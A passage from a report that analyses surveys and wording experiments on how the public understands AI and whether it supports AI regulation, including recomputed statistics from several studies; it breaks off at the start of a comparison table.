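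Products also change after researchers write the answer key. Google Search already used machine learning in 2018, but users saw a page of links. Now, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of US adults at least sometimes see an AI-written summary above the links. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that, on average across several countries, 67% of people thought search engine companies use generative AI always or often. If someone repeated the 2018 experiment today, far more people would probably tick Google Search than the 36% who did then. But many of them would be thinking of the summary, and might still not know that machine learning helps to rank the links.

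One way to avoid these disputes is to ask only about clear cases. In the questionnaire for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents pick the AI application from a combustion engine, a USB stick, an electric pencil sharpener and the face recognition that unlocks a phone. But someone could answer correctly knowing only that AI has something to do with computers and that USB sticks just store files. Such questions also leave out the disputed cases, which matter most for a law because its drafters must decide whether a points table or a scripted chatbot counts as AI.

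### How people think chatbots work

People can recognise a chatbot as AI and still be wrong about how it works. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research. In the survey, 86% correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. But when asked what happens when a chatbot replies, 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses and 6% that a person in the background writes the reply. Only 28% chose the answer that the researchers counted as correct, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned.

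Both the 6% and the 21% are wrong about products such as ChatGPT, but the 21% would be right about an older customer service bot.

The database answer is harder to mark because chatbots do sometimes look things up. By 2025, popular chatbots could search the web before replying and link to what they found. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that an employer's chatbot may be able to search internal documents but not the internet, while another may be able to read the files on a user's computer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem in a quiz for non-experts by specifying a chatbot "that cannot search the web" before offering database lookup as an answer.

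Even so, the answer in the Searchlight survey isn't fully right for a chatbot with web search, mainly because of the word "exact". The chatbot finds pages but still composes its reply by predicting it a piece at a time, so it can misreport what the pages say. Someone who believes that a chatbot retrieves an exact answer has little reason to expect it to invent one, and only 51% of respondents knew that chatbots can make things up.

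Regular chatbot users were no more likely than others to choose the database answer, which suggests that people didn't choose it because they had watched chatbots search the web. Among regular users, 44% chose it and only 27% chose word prediction, the latter almost the same as in the whole sample. Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people how they work. It is unclear how many of the 45% had web search in mind, how many pictured a store of finished answers, and how many used "database" loosely for the text a chatbot learned from.

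### Whether people merge the terms

People don't treat "AI", "automation" and "robotics" as synonyms. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the term people saw affected how often they ticked each product, except for social robots, where the results were about the same. The difference was clearest for industrial robots, which 68% ticked for "robotics" and 65% for "automation", but only 40% for "AI". Even in 2018, when people seem to have mentioned robots more often in describing AI, most did not assume that a factory robot uses AI.

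Some people do conflate AI with robotics. Among respondents shown the word "robotics", 45% ticked virtual assistants, which have no body, and 23% ticked Google Search. Some may have been thinking of "bots", and others may call any clever machine a robot. Answers to Pew's questions about thermostats and email suggest that another minority counts simple automation as AI.

The public applies the terms "AI" and "machine learning" differently from experts. Machine learning is a type of AI, so an expert who ticks a product for "machine learning" must also tick it for "AI". Yet 45% of people ticked Google Search for "machine learning" and only 36% for "AI". For recommendations, the figures were 38% and 28%. Few people in 2018 had probably studied either term, so many may have guessed from the ordinary meaning of the words. They may have thought that a service that suggests films has "learned" about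 its user without being "intelligent".

In the Searchlight survey, a third of respondents thought that AI learned to write from rules that programmers wrote. Experts classify software partly by its technique, but many people seem to call a chatbot AI because it converses, regardless of how they think it works.

However, the choice of word made almost no difference to the answers when Zhang and Dafoe asked, in another part of the 2018 survey, whether AI, robots or both need "careful management".

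## What polls on regulating AI measure

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March 2026, found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025. 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans agreed. Only 13% of adults thought the government was doing enough. In the Searchlight Institute's August 2025 survey, 62% wanted AI to progress with required safety testing, and 67% wanted AI research to be regulated, compared with 15% who wanted no regulation.

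More recent polls show similar unease. In September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

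*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The size of the gap depended partly on the answer options. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. Quinnipiac's question about daily life offered no middle option, and 34% expected AI to do more good than harm while 55% expected the opposite. The five surveys measured opinions of AI, not support for laws.

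### What the questions specify

Pollsters rarely specify a kind of AI or a rule when they ask about regulation. Two academic studies rely on 2023 surveys with the same problem. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a German government survey, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses an American survey.

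| Survey | What people answered | Definition or examples of AI | Rule named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, on regulation | Whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not" | Both, in an earlier question | None |
| Quinnipiac University, on political ads | How the government should handle "AI-generated images or audio" in them | Names one use of AI | A ban, disclosure or no rule |
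| Cremaschi and colleagues | "Should there be legal requirements for AI?" | Neither in the question | None |
| Bullock and colleagues, on slowing AI | "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" | Neither in the question | None, only the aim of slowing AI |
| Bullock and colleagues, on a ban | Support for banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" | Names one kind of AI | A ban on developing it |
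| Baumann and colleagues | How acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system" | Both, before the questions | Not about a rule |
| Pew Research Center, 2021 | How more use of "artificial intelligence computer programs" in daily life makes them feel | Both | Not about a rule |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | The same, about "artificial intelligence (AI)" | Neither | Not about a rule |

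Pew's change of wording affects a well-known trend. In 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Roser notes that Pew reports the two results as one trend. But the 2021 question began with Pew's one-sentence description of AI, and the 2026 question didn't, at a time when chatbots were what people most often thought of first when they heard "AI". The new wording probably didn't produce the whole change, but we can't tell from the two surveys how much of it did come from the wording.

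Quinnipiac told people that AI lets computers do human tasks, "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". That covers both a chatbot and a program that scores loan applications. Interviewers then asked ten other questions before the one on regulation, covering schools, health care, medical scans and, last, whether businesses are open about their use of AI. Someone who answered that the government should do more may have been thinking of companies that hide their use of AI, because the interviewer had just raised that subject.

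The word "enough" also leaves open how much more regulation people want, and some may know little about what the government already does. In a Pew survey of February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. If both polls describe the public accurately, at least 41% of Americans (74 + 67 − 100) think the government should do more but doubt that it could regulate AI effectively.

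People disagree more when a poll asks about specific rules. In a Quinnipiac poll, 45% of respondents wanted the federal government to require disclosure of AI-generated images and audio in political ads, and 38% wanted it to ban them. A general question about regulation would have counted both groups, 83% of respondents, as supporters.

They also worry about different things. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. A law that dealt well with hacking might do nothing about job losses. In the same poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but only 49% thought it was bad for them personally. Second Raven found a similar difference between effects on society and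 on individuals.

### Whether people who know more want different rules

Quinnipiac also asked people how much they knew about AI. Of those who answered "a great deal", 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who answered "hardly anything". In Pew's 2022 recognition test, however, people who recognised more uses of AI were less worried. The two polls were more than three years apart and asked about worry in different ways. They also measured different kinds of knowledge, since Pew tested people and Quinnipiac let them rate themselves. A person who has read a great deal about AI disasters might rate their knowledge highly and still not know that a spam filter uses AI.

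Quinnipiac didn't break down the answers on regulation by how much people said they knew about AI. Graduates were somewhat more likely than other people to think the government was doing too little to regulate AI (80% against 71%), but having a degree is only a rough indicator of knowledge about AI.

Cremaschi and colleagues had better data from a June 2023 poll, in which the polling company Forsa telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over in Germany. About 90% thought there should be legal requirements for AI. Forsa also asked how interested in AI people were, how well informed they felt, whether they had recently come across AI in the media, how they intended to vote, and what they thought of the European Union's planned AI rules.

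The researchers used these answers to build a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect related answers. Each answer has a table of probabilities that depends only on the answers whose arrows point to it. A computer program tried many possible diagrams and favoured those that fitted the data well without too many arrows. The researchers repeated this on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and combined the results, so that an arrow wouldn't depend on a few unusual respondents. They then calculated a *Sobol index* for each pair of answers:

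index = variance of average support between groups ÷ total variance of support.

The index runs from 0%, where knowing a person's group (say, whether they had come across AI in the media) doesn't help predict their support for legal requirements, to 100%, where it predicts their support perfectly.

The published index was 32.9% for people's view of the EU rules, 13.4% for voting intention and 12.3% for media exposure. It was 0.5% each for interest in AI and feeling informed.

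The larger percentages are hard to reconcile with the study's own tables. Support was 92% among people who had come across AI in the media and 82% among people who hadn't. For overall support to be 90%, about one person in five must have been in the second group, and the formula then gives an index of 1.7% rather than 12.3%. The same calculation for views of the EU rules gives about 4.5% rather than 32.9%. The published figures are probably shares of the variation that the model can predict, which is much smaller than the total variation in people's answers. All of the associations are therefore weaker than they look, although the order of the factors stays the same.

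Nearly all Germans surveyed wanted some legal requirements for AI, and how informed they felt had almost nothing to do with whether they did. Their beliefs about AI were more closely related to how strict they wanted the rules to be. Among people who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of people who strongly disagreed.

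Even these opinions may not be firm. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU rules, yet just 8% answered "don't know" when asked their opinion of them. So most people were judging rules they had first heard of during the interview or shortly before it.

### Risk, trust and mixed terms

Bullock and colleagues surveyed 1,099 US adults online between May and July 2023. They measured support for slowing AI down with three statements and support for banning advanced AI with three more, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI down and 4.7 for bans.

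Perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI down and for bans much better than anything else the survey measured. After allowing for trust and personal background, people who rated the risk about 1.6 points higher (one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are) supported slowing AI down by about 0.8 points more on a seven-point scale (0.49 standard deviations) and bans by about 1 point more (0.59 standard deviations). People who trusted AI itself supported both policies less, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI supported them more.

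The survey asked how often people used AI systems or came across news and stories about them, but it didn't test their knowledge. People with more exposure tended to be slightly less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.21, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The link disappeared when the researchers took trust into account.

The questions variously used "AI", "robots/AIs", "large language models" and "chatbots". Bullock and colleagues consider this a strength, since their results don't depend on any one term. But it also means a respondent could have pictured a humanoid robot when rating the danger and ChatGPT when rating their trust, and both answers would count as being about AI in the analysis.

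The trust questions give some idea of how much this matters. Average trust was 3.75 for chatbots, 3.74 for robots, 3.99 for large language models and 4.15 for AI that plays games. People who trusted one usually trusted the others too. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.90 for the four answers. If people have one general feeling about all these technologies, it matters less which one they picture. However, people tend to give similar answers to similar statements in a list, and the questions didn't cover police cameras or programs that decide who gets a loan.

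### Why these links don't show that understanding matters

Neither study can show that understanding AI makes people more or less willing to regulate it, because both surveyed people only once and so can't establish which opinion came first. Worry about AI might lead people to support a ban, or distrust of technology companies might cause both. Some of the questions are also so similar that a link between the answers is almost guaranteed. For example, people who expect AI to cause human extinction are likely to be keener than others to ban AI that is smarter than humans.

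The arrows in Cremaschi and colleagues' Bayesian network can suggest an order of events that, as the researchers acknowledge, their data can't establish. They ruled out some arrows before running the program. For example, they allowed media exposure to affect views on regulation, but not the reverse. That assumption is sensible, but people who want AI regulated may well pay more attention to news about it, and the program couldn't have detected that effect.

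Understanding AI could still affect support for regulation, even if the measured link between them is weak. When 90% of people give the same answer, there is little variation for knowledge to explain. How informed people feel may also differ from how much they know. Learning how AI works might make some people more supportive of regulation and others less, leaving the average unchanged. To test whether understanding matters, researchers would have to explain AI to a randomly chosen group and compare its answers with those of people who got no explanation.

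### Falling acceptance in Switzerland

Baumann and colleagues examined whether opinions changed when generative AI became widely known. They surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. A survey company set quotas for age, gender and language region, and weighted the results to match the population.

After reading the definition, respondents considered seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a therapy, and releasing a prisoner. For each, they rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide and chose how much control humans should keep.

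| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI decision is not acceptable at all | 24% | 30% |
| An AI decision is definitely acceptable | 13% | 10% |
| Only a human should decide, without AI | 18% | 26% |
| A human should decide, with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| AI should decide, with a human checking | 30% | 26% |
| AI should decide alone | 8% | 7% |

The share who found AI decisions unacceptable to any degree rose less, from 47% to 52%, so part of the change may be that people who already had doubts became firmer in them. Acceptance fell significantly for four or five of the seven decisions (the paper gives both numbers). Among women it fell significantly for five, and among men only for loans. People with university degrees changed their views little, while people with less education became more critical.

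In 2023, most people still wanted humans and AI to share these decisions. Acceptance of AI was lowest for prisoner release, ending therapy and hiring in both years, and among the highest for identifying fake news.

Baumann and colleagues link the decline to the generative AI boom but don't claim to have proved that the boom caused it, since much else happened in those 17 months. News reports about chatbots inventing facts may have made people more sceptical of all AI. The researchers accept that the decline may also partly reflect a change in what people consider AI to be. Both surveys used the same definition of AI, and none of its examples was a system like ChatGPT. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Asked whether "an AI system" should decide on a loan, someone in 2022 might have imagined a program trained on repayment records, while someone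 in 2023 might have imagined a chatbot reading the application.

### How the average can change when opinions don't

The same arithmetic as for police cameras and chatbots, with new invented numbers, shows how this could happen. Suppose that 20% of people completely reject loan decisions by a scoring program, and 45% completely reject loan decisions by a chatbot. These opinions stay the same in both years. In 2022, 85% of people picture the scoring program and 15% the chatbot. In 2023, 60% picture the scoring program and 40% the chatbot. The share who find "AI" completely unacceptable is then

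2022: (0.85 × 20%) + (0.15 × 45%) = 23.75%

2023: (0.60 × 20%) + (0.40 × 45%) = 30%.

This is almost exactly the change that Baumann and colleagues found, although nobody in the example changed their mind about either technology. A real change of opinion could also have raised the overall figure from 23.75% to 30%, if the mix had stayed at 85% and 15% while rejection of each technology rose by 6.25 points. The two survey results are consistent with either explanation, or with a combination of them.

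In the example, a change in meaning produces a 6.25-point rise only because the shift towards chatbots and the gap in rejection are both large, at 25 points each. If the gap were only 10 points, more than 60% of the population would have had to switch from one picture of AI to the other. A 25-point shift is more believable, since about three in ten Americans named chatbots as their first association with AI in 2026, and ChatGPT didn't exist four years earlier. But Swiss respondents had just read a definition that pointed them away from chatbots, which should have made the shift smaller. A change in meaning probably explains some, but not all, of the decline.

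A shift in what people mean by "AI" can also hide a change of opinion. If people came to want stricter regulation of every kind of AI, but more of them pictured a kind they considered harmless, overall support for regulation could stay level. The rise in Quinnipiac's figure from 69% to 74% could understate or overstate how much opinion changed. Asking people in each survey what they had pictured would help show which, but neither Quinnipiac nor Baumann and colleagues did.

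### Settled wish or easy agreement

The large majorities may reflect a settled wish for oversight of AI, whatever people take AI to be. Majorities in both American parties think the government is doing too little. People also don't endorse every goal a pollster mentions. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten put great importance on keeping AI under human control, but only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. Most of Searchlight's respondents misdescribed how a chatbot writes its replies, but people can reasonably want AI tested without knowing how it works, just as they can want cars tested for safety without knowing how an engine works.

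People may instead be agreeing because the statements are hard to reject. "Required safety testing" and "human control" sound sensible, and none of these questions mentioned a drawback, such as higher prices or a delay to a useful medical tool. Some people may also tend to agree with whatever they read.

The survey used by Bullock and colleagues allows a rough check of that last possibility, because people rated both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support". A person with consistent views would give two scores that add up to 8, such as 5 and 3. The average scores were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30. If a habit of agreeing raised both scores equally, it added about 0.15 points to each, and average support without it would be 4.75, still clearly above the midpoint of 4. The habit therefore explains little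 of the support, though this check doesn't test whether people had thought about what such regulation would involve.

The German results suggest that both readings are partly right. Among people who thought the EU's rules were too strict, 73% still wanted legal requirements for AI. They seem to sincerely want some law on AI, but the 90% who want legal requirements include both them and people who think the EU's rules are too weak.

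## Experiments that change only the word

Wording experiments test whether people answer differently when a question says "algorithms" or "robots" instead of "AI". Most measure what people think of a system or how much they trust it. In the 2018 experiment that comes closest to regulation, the choice of word made no detectable difference.

### Ten names for a decision-making system

Researchers who study how people react to automated decisions use many names for the systems involved. One team told people that an "algorithm" decided who got a promotion, and another told people that an "AI technology" assessed university applicants. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) asked whether the name alone could change the results. Their own term changed from "intelligent systems" in the 2021 preprint to "algorithmic decision-making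 systems" in the published paper.

The first of two studies recruited 397 adults online, most of them in the United Kingdom. Each person saw one of ten terms, with no description of the system or its purpose, and rated statements about six properties of the system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Term | Easy to picture | Complex | Controllable | Familiar | Human-like | Capable |
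|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.89 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 2.41 | 3.66 | 3.69 | 3.26 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Automated system | 2.65 | 3.19 | 3.64 | 3.46 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Computer | 4.19 | 3.25 | 4.22 | 4.34 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Computer program | 2.91 | 3.51 | 3.91 | 3.80 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Decision support system | 2.05 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.55 | 2.33 | 3.45 |
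| Machine learning | 2.15 | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.79 | 2.09 | 3.69 |
| Robot | 3.46 | 3.82 | 3.93 | 2.54 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.43 | 3.68 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 1.93 | 3.44 |
| Technical system | 2.50 | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.54 | 1.74 | 3.88 |

The term affected all six ratings. It accounted for 44% of the variation in familiarity and 36% in how easily people could picture what it described, but only 14% in controllability and 11% in complexity. The largest differences are the least surprising, since people see computers every day and few have knowingly come across a sophisticated statistical model.

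The ratings of control and human-likeness are more relevant to regulation. People rated AI as less controllable than a computer, a computer program or a robot. They also rated it as more human-like than every other term except "decision support system", from which it didn't differ significantly. The human-likeness statements were about having a mind (intentions, beliefs, free will), not a body, which may explain why AI scored higher than a robot. Even AI's average was well below the midpoint of 3, so people generally disagreed that it has these traits.

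"Computers" also drew a more favourable reaction than "robots" or "new technologies" in an experiment at b<>com, a French research institute. For *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon collected words related to AI in a study of 705 people, then tested in a second study of 552 how such words affected anxiety about AI. The result fits the ratings in the table, where the computer is the most familiar, most controllable and least human-like of the ten. "New technologies" names no particular device, so the word "new" may be enough to make some people uneasy. Anxious people may well want stricter rules, but the researchers measured only anxiety.

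Langer and colleagues then asked their participants to compare the system with a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather, identifying faces, diagnosing mental illness and predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. The term made no significant difference to these ratings. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.27 points. The task mattered far more. People thought machines did best at predicting the weather and worst at diagnosing mental illness, a gap of 1.8 points.

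The researchers suggest that the comparison with humans led people to treat every term as simply "not a human". Their analysis could also have missed some differences, because it averaged each term's effect across all thirteen tasks. If "robot" raised people's expectations for one task and lowered them for another, the effects would have cancelled out.

### How fair it is for an AI to judge Chris

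In the second study, 622 people read a short story about an employee named Chris. Langer and colleagues took the stories from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, who had used the word "algorithm". In one story, the system uses records of past breakdowns to tell Chris which part of a factory's machinery to check. In the other, the system evaluates Chris's performance at a customer service centre by analysing the content and tone of his calls. Each person read one story, in which the decision-maker was either "a manager" or the system, described by one of six terms, so only about 45 people read each version. They rated how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted its quality, from 1 to 7.

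| Decision-maker | Fairness, call centre | Trust, call centre | Fairness, factory | Trust, factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
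| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

In the call centre, "artificial intelligence" got the lowest ratings for fairness and trust. After the researchers allowed for people's interest in technology, the "sophisticated statistical model" scored 1.0 points higher than AI for fairness and 1.1 points higher for trust. The "algorithm" scored 0.7 points higher for fairness and 0.6 for trust. The "robot" scored 0.5 points higher for trust, but its advantage in fairness could have been due to chance, as could the small advantages of "automated system" and "computer program" on both ratings.

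Langer and colleagues describe these as overall differences, but the estimates apply only to the call centre. In the factory, the fairness ratings for the six terms are all between 5.56 and 5.91, and "sophisticated statistical model" gets the lowest ratings for both fairness and trust instead of the highest. The researchers tentatively suggest that people pay more attention to the name when they already doubt that a machine should do the job.

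Some of the call centre results may also be flukes. The researchers compared five terms with AI on two ratings, which makes ten tests. Zhang and Dafoe applied a correction for ten tests to their ten products. With the same correction here, only the two results for the "sophisticated statistical model" would remain significant. That is also the only term that contains a compliment. People may have trusted the model more because it was called "sophisticated", and might have thought better of a "sophisticated AI" too.

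Participants also answered seven more questions about the procedure, such as whether it was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. The term did not significantly change the average of these answers. The researchers point out that opposite effects on different questions could have cancelled out, but the result makes it less likely that the term changed people's general sense of whether Chris was treated fairly.

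The name affected fairness ratings much less than the job did. People rated the AI 2.6 points fairer in the factory than in the call centre, about two and a half times the gain from calling it a sophisticated statistical model. In the call centre, they also thought a manager was much fairer than the machine, whatever the machine was called.

Lee found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager when the job was assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result for "computer program" and "robot", but for the other four terms people trusted the machine significantly less than the manager. They conclude that a researcher's choice of word could decide whether a finding seems to replicate. But Lee's own word, "algorithm", was among those four, so the word can't be the only reason the two studies differed.

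A follow-up on trust, *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, cites two earlier studies, also cited by Langer and colleagues, that seem to show "AI" improving people's opinions instead. In the first, which was about hiring, people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm". In the second, which was about university admissions, they preferred an "AI" to a human. The studies therefore differed in setting as well as wording.

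None of this shows whether "artificial intelligence" made participants think of a different machine or only sounded worse. Langer and colleagues asked participants to explain in their own words the term they were given, which could help settle the question, but the paper doesn't include their answers.

### Trust in institutions that use AI

Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, tested how mentioning AI affects trust in the people who use it. Between July 2020 and April 2021, they collected 18,758 answers from US adults through Google Surveys, which asked each person one question online. Some people rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the people in charge of American police precincts to do what is best for society. Others rated precincts "that use Artificial Intelligence systems", or precincts that use another tool.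 Collins and Jones did the same for companies, hospitals and government agencies, but AI was the only tool they mentioned for hospitals and agencies. About 600 to 900 people answered each version of the question.

| Tool mentioned | Police precincts | Companies | Hospitals | Government agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.53 | 3.76 | 4.38 | 3.05 |
| Artificial intelligence systems | 3.73 | 3.34 | 4.02 | 3.24 |
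| Machine learning algorithms | 3.98 | 3.47 | not asked | not asked |
| Smartphone apps | 4.32 | 3.53 | not asked | not asked |
| Implicit bias training | 4.02 | 3.29 | not asked | not asked |
| Mindfulness training | 4.50 | 3.90 | not asked | not asked |

AI lowered trust in the police by 0.80 points, in companies by 0.42 and in hospitals by 0.36, and all three drops were much larger than chance would explain. Trust in the police fell from above the midpoint of the scale to below it. Mindfulness training made little difference, so not just any extra phrase has this effect. But training against implicit bias (unconscious prejudice) lowered trust in companies slightly more than AI did, so part of AI's effect may come from suspicion of new practices in general.

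These drops aren't purely effects of a word, because a police precinct that uses AI differs from one that may not use it. Comparing "artificial intelligence" with "machine learning" comes closer to changing only the name, though machine learning is only one part of AI. The drop was larger for AI than for machine learning, by 0.25 points for the police and 0.13 points for companies. Collins and Jones didn't test these two gaps directly. Judging by which of their other results reached significance, the answers had a standard deviation of very roughly 2 points, which would give each gap a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The gap for the police is probably real, but the one for companies could easily be due to chance.

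The effect of the same word varied much more between institutions, from a loss of 0.80 points for the police to a gain of about 0.2 for government agencies. The gain may be a fluke, since it only just reached significance and was one of twelve comparisons. Even without it, the loss for the police was about twice the loss for companies or hospitals. The questions didn't define AI, partly because Google limited each one to 175 characters, so the institution named may have changed what people took the word to mean. People asked about the police may have thought of face recognition, and people asked about hospitals may have thought of software that reads scans.

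Collins and Jones asked only about trust, so their results don't show whether people who trusted the police less for using AI also wanted a law against it.

### Whether AI and robots need careful management

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, which asked Americans which products use "AI" or "robotics", also included an experiment with a question closer to policy. *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the report by the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the experiment, in which each respondent rated one of three statements, chosen at random: that AI, that robots, or that "AI and robots" require careful management. The question came from a 2017 survey by Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, which had asked about robots and AI together.

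The questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the answers for each version.

| Statement about | Number of people | Totally agree | Tend to agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 667 | 54% | 31% | 4% | 11% |
| Robots | 677 | 52% | 30% | 8% | 10% |
| AI and robots | 656 | 51% | 30% | 5% | 13% |

Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. The researchers scored answers from 2 (totally agree) to −2 (totally disagree), with no middle option. The average was 1.49 for "AI", 0.03 lower for "AI and robots" and 0.09 lower for "robots". An F-test across the three groups gave F(2, 1997) = 1.92 and p = 0.146, which means that if the wording had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur about 15% of the time.

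That doesn't prove that the wording had no effect, but it does limit how large the effect could be. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a standard error of 0.05 for the difference between "robots" and "AI". The 95% interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is therefore

−0.09 ± (1.96 × 0.05) = −0.188 to +0.008.

Asking about "robots" instead of "AI" could have lowered the average by up to about 0.19 points, or raised it by up to about 0.01, on a scale that spans 4 points. The experiment rules out anything much bigger. A drop of 0.19 points would require about one person in five to move from "totally agree" to "tend to agree", or about one in ten to move from "tend to agree" to "tend to disagree". A similar calculation for the share of people who agreed, ignoring the survey weights, gives a range from 6 percentage points lower for "robots" to 2 points higher.

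The interval only just includes zero, so we can't conclude that the answers were the same. If there is a real difference, Americans thought robots needed slightly less careful management than AI. That would fit Langer and colleagues' finding that people consider robots more controllable.

The difference was small even though people in the same survey were much less likely to connect industrial robots with "AI" than with "robotics". People evidently can associate the two words with different machines and still want both managed carefully. This suggests that confusing AI with robots has little effect on support for controlling them, at least when the question is this general.

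However, more than half of respondents gave the strongest possible answer, so a more alarming term than "AI" could hardly have raised the average. A milder term, such as "computer programs", could have lowered it considerably, but Zhang and Dafoe didn't test one. There is probably even less room for an increase now than in 2018. A list of AI polls kept by the research project AI Impacts includes a 2023 GovAI survey whose title says that Americans and Europeans "overwhelmingly and increasingly" agree that AI needs careful management.

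"Careful management" is also vague enough for almost anyone to accept, because it leaves open who should manage the technology and how. A factory owner who puts a fence around a robot arm is managing it carefully, and so is a government that requires a licence for it. In the same survey, 41% of people supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, so the 82% must include people from both sides.

The order of the questions may also have made the groups more alike. Just before this experiment, every respondent read a definition of AI and five examples, drawn at random from a list that included blocking spam, translating languages and helping run factories. People who then read a statement about "robots" may still have been thinking about AI.

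### Experiments since ChatGPT

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only the term for AI and then measured support for a named law. Bullock and colleagues' survey measured support for bans, but it used different terms in different questions, so it doesn't show how changing the term within a question would affect the answers.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) changed many words at once while keeping the content the same. In their experiment, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems. Half of the texts described the systems in human terms, saying for example that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half used plainer language, saying instead that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".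 Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

The human-like language had little or no effect on any of these opinions. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their opinions did change, so the questions could detect a shift. Hou and colleagues accept that human-like language might still have an effect through years of repetition, which a single session can't test. In an earlier experiment, reported in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) similarly found that human-like descriptions of products made no overall difference to trust.

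Pictures are a more direct way to change what people have in mind. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed people in a nationally representative survey a picture of a virtual assistant, a personal robot or a menacing AI from a film, or no picture. The pictures alone didn't change opinions on developing, funding or banning AI, though they made some difference in combination with the accompanying text. A ban is a definite policy, unlike "careful management", so this is some evidence that support for regulation doesn't depend on whether people picture a virtual assistant or a menacing film AI. It is weaker evidence about first impressions, because someone shown a film robot may keep thinking of whatever AI meant to them before.

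Other recent work has varied the argument about AI instead of the name. For instance, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) studied how people respond to competing accounts of AI as a help to the environment and as a heavy user of energy.

### From opinions of AI to support for rules

The word used for a system sometimes changes what people think of it, while the best test on a policy-like question found no clear effect. But these experiments compared different pairs of words and measured different outcomes. Dividing the difference in average answers between two words by the standard deviation of the answers puts the results on roughly the same scale.

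| Words compared | What people rated | Difference in points | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
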